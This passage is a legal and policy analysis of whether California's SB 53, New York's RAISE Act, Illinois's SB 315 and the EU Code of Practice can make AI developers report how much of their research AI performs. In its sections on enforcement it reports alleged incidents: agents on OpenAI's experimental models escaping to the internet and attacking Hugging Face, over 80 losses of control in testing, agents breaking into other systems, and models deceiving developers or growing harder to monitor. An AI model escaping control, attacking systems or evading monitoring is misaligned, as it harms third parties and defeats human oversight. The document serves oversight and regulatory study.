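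The worry about runaway progress is harder to fit within the law's definition, because faster research is not an incident, even if it gives governments less time to prepare. Internal use of a model could arguably qualify if it might speed up the creation of a successor that then helps someone build a biological weapon. The definition covers a developer's "development" and "use" of a model, and the incident need only involve "a frontier model", which could be the successor. But the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model's use must contribute materially to the harm. Each extra step between the research and the harm gives a developer a reason to leave the risk out.

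A summary may contain no figures even when the full assessment has many. For example, a 60-page assessment might record the share of research tasks that AI leads and the share of code changes that experts review, then conclude that the risk is low because the company's monitoring works well. The developer could send the state one page that gives the conclusion and describes the monitoring, and that page would be a summary in the ordinary sense of the word.

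A lawyer seeking the figure would probably start with the Legislature's findings, where it calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. Under the act, courts must also interpret its provisions liberally to achieve its purposes. Summaries are hardly standardised if each company chooses what to include, so a court could read subdivision (d) as requiring at least the main facts behind a developer's conclusion.

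The Legislature listed particular contents where it wanted them: seven items for every transparency report, four more for those of large developers, and four for the system that receives incident reports. It listed none for internal-use summaries. Even if a court construed "assessment" liberally enough to require a percentage, it would also have to choose the denominator, and the statute offers no basis for preferring research tasks to code changes or computing power.

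A narrower argument is more likely to succeed. Suppose a developer's assessment concludes that the risk is low because AI leads only a quarter of research tasks and people closely supervise the rest. If that share then rises to 60% and the next summary repeats the conclusion without mentioning the change, the attorney general could argue that the summary is misleading under subdivision (e). This would help the state challenge an outdated conclusion, but only if the developer had relied on the figure in its own assessment and someone told the attorney general about the new one.

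### What the Legislature took out

The bill's history is also evidence against interpreting it as requiring a figure. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. He then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53 was meant to put the group's recommendations into law.

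In July 2025, the bill would have required developers to publish on their websites their assessments of risk from internal use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee also proposed yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final debate, shows that amendments of September 5 removed both provisions and much else.

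| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments | Published online, with redactions | Summary sent confidentially to the state |
| Timing | A schedule in days, set by the developer | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer |
| Safety document | Describes procedures "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic |
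| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Reportable loss of control | Causes death, injury or damage to property | Causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The change to internal-use assessments matters most for AI-performed research. Under the July text, the public would have seen any figure in a developer's assessment for the share of research done by AI, unless the company redacted it and gave a reason. Now the developer can leave the figure out of its summary without telling anyone outside the company that it existed.

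The auditors were to check whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, so they could have verified a figure for AI's share of research only if the protocol promised one. The power the attorney general lost would not have helped, because it covered only the definition of a "large developer". No version of the bill described in these analyses let an agency decide which figures companies must report.

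The sponsors gave up these provisions in response to opposition, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second hearing on September 11. The analysis adds that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company resisting a demand for the percentage of its research done by AI would quote that sentence.

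The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected that a summary every three months was unnecessary. They also warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the information could reach criminals or foreign adversaries. They considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

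If these groups opposed a summary with no fixed contents, they would surely oppose a required figure. But their security argument would be weaker against it. They supported that argument by quoting the expert group's advice to be careful with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities". An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to break in from the percentage of research tasks that AI leads. A competitor might learn something from it, but that is a separate objection.

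Anthropic supported SB 53. In a letter reproduced in the Assembly's analysis, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. It also argued that without a common legal standard, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. That argument applies well to figures on the share of research done by AI, since a company that publishes them alone gives rivals information and gets none back. It is harder to predict whether Anthropic would regard a fixed measure of that share as disclosure or as a technical mandate.

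LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the amended bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, he said that it "does a little, not enough".

### A figure in the developer's own framework

A developer can still make reporting on AI-performed research binding on itself by committing to it in its published framework, even though legislators did not require it. The developer must comply with its framework as well as write one, and section 22757.15 makes a failure to comply punishable. For example, a framework might state that the company will measure the share of research tasks led by AI every quarter, include the result in its internal-use summary, and require a senior review once the share passes 50%. The attorney general could then seek a penalty if the company stopped measuring or ignored the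 threshold.

The company could drop the commitment whenever it wanted, because a developer may change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that this lets a company discard a commitment even when that makes the public less safe. Still, the company would have to drop the figure publicly and give a reason, whereas it could stop reporting the figure in blog posts without explanation.

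The enforcement rule also creates a bad incentive, because a company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise, while a vague one, such as monitoring the role of AI in research "as appropriate", is almost impossible to break. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep numbers out of the framework, even if its researchers were already collecting them.

Standards could, however, push developers toward measuring AI-performed research. Under (a)(1), each framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body adopted a method for measuring AI-performed research, or leading companies agreed on one, every large developer in California would have to address it in its framework. This requirement is roughly like the "comply or explain" rules in corporate governance,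 under which a company either follows a code or explains why it does not. It may be even weaker, because a developer could describe its general approach to standards without discussing each one.

No such consensus appears to exist yet, since even Anthropic and OpenAI, which both drew on Epoch AI's work, measured different things. The statute does not define "industry-consensus" or name anyone to decide when a practice qualifies. An agreed method, which the companies could create without waiting for the state to act, would probably matter more than any argument over the word "assessment" because it would supply the denominator that the law lacks.

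### What state agencies could do

The Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for large developers to submit their internal-use summaries confidentially. It could use an online form that asks for the share of research performed by AI and explains how to calculate it. SB 53 doesn't forbid the office from asking for this figure, but no stated rule requires developers to provide it, and some would not.

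The office's power to create the mechanism probably does not include a power to decide what goes through it, although the office could argue that it does. SB 53 expressly allows the office to issue regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that companies may follow in place of California's. The Legislature defined this small power in detail, so it probably did not mean to grant a much larger one by implication.

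The attorney general may have more practical influence. Only that office can seek penalties, so companies would pay attention if it published a view on what makes an internal-use summary compliant. It could, for instance, announce that it expects a summary to include any measure of research automation that the underlying assessment relies on. Courts would not have to agree, and the announcement could not create a duty to measure anything, but it would make the narrower argument about misleading summaries more credible.

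By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must review recent developments and recommend changes, but only to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In theory, it could propose that a company count as a frontier developer once AI does a certain share of its research, which would force companies near the threshold to calculate that share. But the department must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify, and a definition based on AI's share of research would meet neither criterion.

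The law also gives the Office of Emergency Services no clear way to pass information about internal use to the legislators who could change the law. From January 2027 the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover internal-use summaries. The office and the attorney general may also send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the statute does not mention the summaries there either. Legislators could therefore debate a reporting requirement without knowing what companies already report.

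SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a city such as San Francisco wanted the companies based there to report how much of their research AI performs, it would therefore have to present the rule as being about something else, such as employment.

### The first year of the law

Developers have discussed AI-performed research in their public risk reporting, although no rule specified which measures to use. Anthropic, for example, has cited its staff survey on productivity and its own judgement of how much AI speeds up its research. Both measure speed rather than the share of research that AI performs. Their use still shows that a developer may consider research automation relevant to risk, which it would have to believe before including a figure in an assessment.

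Outsiders cannot tell whether such evidence reaches the Office of Emergency Services, because the quarterly summaries are confidential. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these summaries, yearly framework updates and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". They give the state regular information, but if one quarter's summary describes monitoring and the next describes staff training, a reader could not tell from them whether AI was doing more of the research.

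A court case has since shown how much can happen inside a company before the state learns of it. In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over events that began in its research environment. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

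The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that violate other laws. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, and SB 53 prohibits similar conduct. But the older laws are more useful to him, because SB 53 provides for a capped penalty, while he is asking the court for an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance.

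The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these episodes may not have been reportable under SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The summer drafts would also have counted a loss of control that damaged property. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can also count under SB 53, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A regular reporting duty would produce figures like the count of more than 80, which, according to the complaint, came out in OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general's office.

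Those dealings suggest another way to find out what share of a company's research AI performs. At the end of September, Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on*, 2026). The attorney general can use a subpoena to obtain records that a summary leaves out. In a suitable investigation, he could ask how much of a company's monitoring code AI wrote and how much of it people had checked.

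OpenAI's response, as Bonta describes it, shows the limits of that approach. He alleges that the company supplied little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but even a cooperative company would be answering questions about one set of events, using whatever records it had kept. The attorney general could not use those answers to track figures over time or compare the company with its rivals.

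An injunction or settlement could go further and require OpenAI to report on its internal agents at fixed intervals, but it would bind only OpenAI. A separate case covers more of the industry. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four private groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. Among other things, they cite the developers' statements that AI will soon begin to improve itself without human intervention. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so plaintiffs may test whether they can enforce SB 53's duties through the Unfair Competition Law. Even if they can, they would be enforcing a duty to send a summary, with the same gaps.

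### Verification and amendment

People who have studied SB 53 disagree about how far the state can check what companies tell it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote a year earlier that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

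The critics' reading fits the text better. SB 53 provides for no inspections and, since the September amendments, no audits. Its whistleblower protections are useful, particularly for employees who assess the risk of serious incidents, since a company may not punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general. Such an employee could reveal that a company had stopped collecting a figure it had promised in its framework, or had changed the denominator to make the figure look better. But relying on employees to come forward is likely to catch flagrant misconduct and miss honest counting errors.

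The Carnegie report is more persuasive on what California can still decide. It lists the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks and the sorting of incident information among the choices the state will make as it implements the law. If officials persuade companies to write more detailed frameworks, research automation is a natural subject for the extra detail. The state may also be gaining the expertise to ask for it, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's expert group, has gone to Anthropic.

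Ziosi and colleagues also write that California will have to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement, and they call SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last word. If the state wants every large developer to report a figure on AI-performed research, it would have to amend the law. Guidance could encourage companies to report one, and frameworks could bind those that choose to, but a company that reported no figure would still be complying with the law.

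Amending SB 53 may be faster than it sounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to update any national law, but considers such power less pressing for states because busy legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of bills a year. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, and legislators returned to the subject with new bills in December 2026. Subdivision (d) already provides for a filing with a default schedule and a recipient, and section 22757.13 keeps that filing confidential. Legislators would only need to specify the quantity and require developers to report it whether or not they consider it evidence of catastrophic risk.

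## New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act requires nearly the same filings as SB 53, but it also creates an office with express power to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements. That office might be able to require a figure for AI's share of research without new legislation. The answer depends on how courts read one short section of the Act, and on a line of New York cases about the limits of agency power.

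### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 amendment

The bill that New York's Legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the business news site PYMNTS, it would have barred developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also would have required them to send their safety protocols to the state's homeland security division and the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that the bill as first introduced would also have made large developers hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement before the bill passed.

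Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after the Legislature promised to change it with a second law, known in New York as a chapter amendment. A New York governor cannot rewrite a bill, but can make signing it conditional on such a promise. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

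Legislators introduced the chapter amendment, numbered S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, on January 6, 2026. The second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley that also gives the introduction date. The amendment replaced the original text with a new article of the General Business Law, which defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power. The new article also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost $1 million instead of $10 million and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

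### Where New York departs from California

Much of the new article copies SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ban on misleading statements and the rule that an incident report must state whether internal use was involved. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, differs from California's mainly in these ways:

| Subject | California | New York |
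|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Sharing of those summaries | No stated power | The office may send them to other government bodies |
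| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Cost of oversight | No charge on developers | Large developers share it |
| Agency rules | Only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules | To carry out the whole article |
| Yearly report to legislators | Covers incidents | Covers incidents and anything else the office thinks relevant to safety |
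| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The RAISE Act's wording on frameworks is closer to the summer drafts that California abandoned than to SB 53, the law it passed. One vague sentence about internal use would probably satisfy SB 53, but a developer would have a harder time arguing that such a sentence described its practice "in detail", as the RAISE Act requires. A developer could still describe in detail how it monitors its agents without measuring how much research they do.

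The office's control over timing matters more. A developer could move to yearly summaries in California by writing a letter, but in New York it needs the office's agreement. The office could require in exchange that the developer report the share of its research done by AI in the meantime. A developer that refused would have to keep filing every three months. This gives the office modest leverage without any new rule.

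Penalties also add up faster in New York. If each missing quarterly summary counted as one violation, a company that never filed would owe up to $10 million in the first year, compared with $4 million in California. The Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so enforcement depends on the attorney general and, for registration, the office.

The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which could exclude the internal models that matter most here. A model on sale to the public clearly qualifies, but one that a laboratory uses only at its San Francisco headquarters may not. If researchers in the company's New York office also use the model, it is probably operating partly in the state. A developer might therefore be able to keep its most advanced internal model outside the Act by denying its New York staff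 access. The state office could not prevent this by rule, because it has no power to widen the Act's scope.

The office may share summaries with other government bodies, so a figure collected in New York could be useful elsewhere. It must also consider sending them to the state's attorney general, who could compare a company's private figure with its public statements. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a secure channel that already exists for financial regulation. If New York collected quarterly figures on the share of research done by AI, California officials could then see them even though their own law does not require them.

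The summaries' confidentiality is slightly less certain than in California because of an apparent drafting mistake. The Act exempts from New York's public records law any report on internal-use risk made under section 1421. But the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, while section 1421 covers frameworks and other published documents. A court would probably still treat the summaries as exempt, since the Act also requires the office to limit access to them and no other report fits the description. A company asked to hand over a sensitive percentage would want the Legislature to correct the reference first.

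### The power to make rules

Section 1429 authorises the office to "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose. The Act gives a non-exhaustive list of three examples: information after an incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

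A company would first object that the Act only lets the office "consider" further reporting. Elsewhere the Act provides that the office "may adopt regulations" recognising federal reporting rules, so the Legislature knew how to grant a power to adopt regulations. On this view, the office may consider further reporting but would have to ask legislators to require it.

That reading seems wrong. An agency doesn't need a law's permission to consider an idea, and another section already directs the office to recommend changes to the law in its yearly report. The sentence is also in a section headed "Rulemaking authority", directly after the power to adopt rules, so it most naturally describes what those rules may contain. MultiState likewise lists it as part of the department's authority to regulate. But the Legislature could have avoided the argument by writing "require", and a court that wanted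 to read the power narrowly could rely on the word the Legislature used instead.

The examples also give the office only limited support. Companies already write frameworks, and they collect information after an incident to respond to it, but measuring the share of research done by AI might require a company to build new systems for classifying its work. Courts often read general words in light of the examples beside them, so a lawyer could argue that the office may ask for information companies already have but cannot make them produce new statistics. The words "including but not limited to" weaken this argument but do not defeat it.

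The office could reduce the risk by requiring the figure in the quarterly internal-use summary. The Act doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a rule that did would implement an existing duty, which the first sentence of section 1429 allows. The rule could, for instance, require the summary to give any measure of research automation that the developer's assessment relies on, along with its denominator. Developers would then have an explicit duty to file the number, whereas the argument available in California is the narrower one that leaving it out can be misleading.

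A stricter rule could require every large developer to measure its AI research share, even if its assessment didn't use that figure. This rule would probably need the second sentence too, because it would create a new duty rather than only add detail to an existing one. It would also be far more useful, since a company could avoid the milder rule by leaving research automation out of its assessments.

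The office might also be able to require figures on AI-performed research through the disclosure statement. Large developers need a current statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and it must contain "all the information required by the office". Read alone, those words would let the office ask for almost anything. But the Act then lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, which suggests that the statement is meant to identify companies rather than report on their research.

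Timing is also a problem, because a company normally renews the statement only every two years, and Anthropic's share rose steeply within months. A company must also renew the statement after a "material change", so if the form included the share, a large rise would require a new filing. The office would have to set a threshold, perhaps ten percentage points, or each company would decide for itself. The office could fine a company $1,000 a day, without going to court, for failing to file or to correct false information, but that comes to only $365,000 a year.

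The exemption for internal-use reports might not protect a figure in the disclosure statement. The company would have to rely on the general trade secret protection in New York's public records law, and the office could not create a new exemption by rule. The quarterly summary is therefore the better choice for both frequency and secrecy.

### Would a rule survive *Boreali*?

Even a broad grant of power has limits in New York, because the state constitution leaves policymaking to the Legislature. The leading case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The Public Health Council, which had the power to deal with any matter affecting public health, banned smoking in a wide range of indoor public places. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck down the ban. It held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators, however broadly its power was worded.

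The court relied on four circumstances. The council had weighed health against economic and social interests, for example by exempting bars and small restaurants. It had written a complete set of rules itself instead of filling in the details of a policy the Legislature had chosen. Legislators had debated smoking many times without reaching agreement. The council had needed no special expertise in public health to write the rules. Later courts treat these circumstances as guidelines, so an agency can still win if one of them weighs against it.

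Two later decisions show how much the wording of the statute matters. In 2014 the Court of Appeals struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks, finding that the city's Board of Health had made a policy choice about how far to interfere with what people drink. In 2018 the same court upheld the board's rule requiring flu vaccinations for young children in city-regulated child care. A vaccination requirement is arguably more intrusive than a limit on drink sizes, but the Legislature had specifically given the board authority over vaccination.

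A rule on AI-performed research looks more like the vaccination rule. The Legislature specifically mentioned additional reporting, and it already requires large developers to report regularly on internal use. The office would be adding one number to that report, not making policy without legislative guidance. It also would not be deciding how much automation is acceptable, because a company where AI led 90% of research tasks would have the same right to continue as one where AI led 10%.

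Expertise is also a reason to leave the definition to the office, though a less clear one. A usable definition of AI-performed research has to specify what counts as a task, when AI "leads" one and how to treat work that people and agents share. Legislators are poorly placed to make those choices and revise them every year. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, mainly regulates banks and insurers, and Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that the Act extends the Department's authority to AI developers outside finance. The Department has long experience of designing and checking standard filings, but much less of machine learning.

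The department also won a case of this kind in 2022, when the Court of Appeals upheld its rule that people who recommend life insurance and annuities must act in the customer's best interest, and found that the department had acted within its authority. That rule changed how thousands of people did their jobs, while a reporting rule would change only what a few companies count and file. But the department had supervised the insurance industry for generations and had wide statutory powers over it.

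The case against such a rule would rest mainly on the political bargain behind the Act. Hochul made her signature conditional on amendments that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, brought the Act more in line with California's. In a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, she praised the result for "creating a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. A developer could argue that the Legislature chose common requirements for both states, and that the office would undo that choice by requiring a figure California does not. A supporter of the rule could reply that the Legislature also gave the office the power to add reporting requirements, which California's agencies cannot do, so it cannot have wanted the two states' requirements to stay identical.

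The office's reasons would matter at least as much as the text. The Act is about catastrophic risk from particular kinds of incident. If the office said that governments need the figure because AI progress may be accelerating, a court might see a new policy on the speed of AI development, even though the concern is serious. The office would have a stronger case if it explained that heavy automation can let a model evade its developer's oversight, a risk the Act already requires frameworks to address.

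A 2018 case, *LeadingAge New York v. Shah*, illustrates the danger. The Court of Appeals upheld the state health department's limit on how much state money health care providers could spend on executive pay, because the department was responsible for how providers used state funds. But the court struck down the department's restriction on high pay from other sources, because it was no longer about protecting state money. An AI research share filed as evidence about oversight resembles the limit the court upheld, while a rule that made companies slow down once the share passed 50% would be closer to the restriction it struck down.

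Legislative debate could weaken the office's position over time. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second law that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and would require audits by state-licensed auditors. If legislators repeatedly considered and rejected bills that required figures on AI-performed research, a later rule requiring them would look more like the smoking ban in *Boreali*. One unsuccessful bill would prove little, because the Legislature in that case had failed to agree on dozens.

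A narrow rule would probably survive if it applied only to large developers, put the figure in the confidential quarterly summary, tied it to the risk that models escape oversight, and avoided exemptions based on a company's commercial position. Requiring publication would be riskier because the office would have to weigh the public's interest in the figure against its value to competitors. The Act's redaction clause covers only documents that companies publish under section 1421, so the rule would also need its own protection for trade secrets. Either kind of rule would have to withstand the federal challenges that threaten state AI laws generally.

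### The office's first months

The office, now named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is very new. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits him better to designing a filing than to assessing what goes on inside a laboratory.

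In November Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its researchers could also test possible definitions of the AI research share before the office puts one into a rule. The office could in principle hire people to check the figures without asking legislators for more money, because large developers pay its operating costs.

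DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, will lead the unit and that hiring is under way. The unit will also develop policy proposals, so it, like DIGIT, could push for figures on AI-performed research.

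These accounts describe the office's hiring and registration work, not rulemaking. To adopt an ordinary rule, DIGIT would have to publish a proposal in the *State Register* (the state's official journal of rules), estimate its costs and take public comments for at least 60 days. Companies would presumably use that period to argue about the denominator, which would be useful in itself. The office also has competing work. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes Hochul's plan for it to oversee the state's digital technology laws as well as its AI laws.

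Starting in January 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it does not reveal trade secrets or compromise security. The office could therefore tell legislators what the quarterly summaries show about research automation, or that they show very little, and recommend an amendment.

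### Illinois and independent audits

A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Chip Dispatch, its requirements are similar to California's and New York's, but it also requires independent audits of safety compliance, which legislators in both states dropped from their own bills.

If a company reported the share of its research performed by AI, an auditor could compare that figure with the company's logs and check whether the company had changed its definition since the previous quarter. But a compliance auditor can only check what the law or the company's own framework requires. If neither mentions AI-performed research, a company could pass the audit without ever having measured it.

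The New York and Illinois laws could be stronger together than either is alone. If DIGIT required the figure and a company also promised to provide it in its nationwide framework, an auditor in Illinois could have grounds to check the number the company files in New York. Without that promise, New York would have to verify the figure itself, but its Act doesn't provide for audits or inspections.

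## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU Code of Practice, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, mentions the automation of AI research. Its signatories must describe how they use each model to develop others, but they do not have to quantify that use. The European Commission has broad powers to request a figure, and it started using those powers to question AI companies in the second half of 2026.

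### How a voluntary code fits a binding law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

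Article 55 largely leaves open how companies should meet its requirements, and the Code supplies one method. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments on safety and security, each with detailed "measures". A company that signs can point to these when the Commission asks how it meets Article 55, while any other company has to show that its own methods are adequate.

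The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. They could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. But following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission can fine companies only for violating the Act, not for breaking the Code. If the Code required a figure on AI-performed research, a signatory that left it out would mainly lose its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

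The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Article 55 still binds these three companies if they offer a sufficiently advanced model in the EU, but they have not committed to writing the Model Reports that the Code describes. If a figure were required only through the Code, at least one of the largest American developers would therefore not have to report it.

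### What the AI Office can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91). It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model (Article 92), require a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

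The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with companies as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers in reserve. The Office soon used those powers, however. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24 and writes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

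The Office then sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office did so after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In asking for the number of incidents, the Commission requested a count of events inside a laboratory, so asking what share of research is done by AI would not be very different.

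The power to evaluate models is of limited use for obtaining figures on AI-performed research. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request any level of access that a company gives its own employees, including access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. An expert could use that access to test how well a model designs experiments. But the evidence of how many experiments it has designed is in the company's task records and code repositories, so the Office would still have to request that evidence under Article 91.

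Anything a company sends falls under Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and limits officials to data strictly necessary for their work. They must also delete data once they no longer need it. But an AI research share is most useful when officials can compare it with earlier figures, so the Office would need to explain from the outset why it was keeping the figures. If a case moves towards a fine, the implementing regulation normally lets named outside lawyers and experts for the accused company read the whole file. The file might include a rival's research share, but the lawyers and experts could not pass that figure on to their client.

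The Office may struggle to check what it receives. According to Pisonero Hernández, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks such access is necessary but would not be enough, because companies still partly define the key terms of the rules the Office enforces. The share of research performed by AI would be another such term.

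### What signatories must assess and report

Every signatory must assess four specified risks, including loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and they list "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a possible cause. A developer in California can argue that automated research is several steps removed from any catastrophe, but a signatory of the Code would have trouble doing so because the Code already links such research to a risk that signatories must assess.

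An appendix also lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to automate AI research and development". Signatories must consider these capabilities when they identify a model's risks. But a company could report test scores for that capability without disclosing how much of the company's research the model does.

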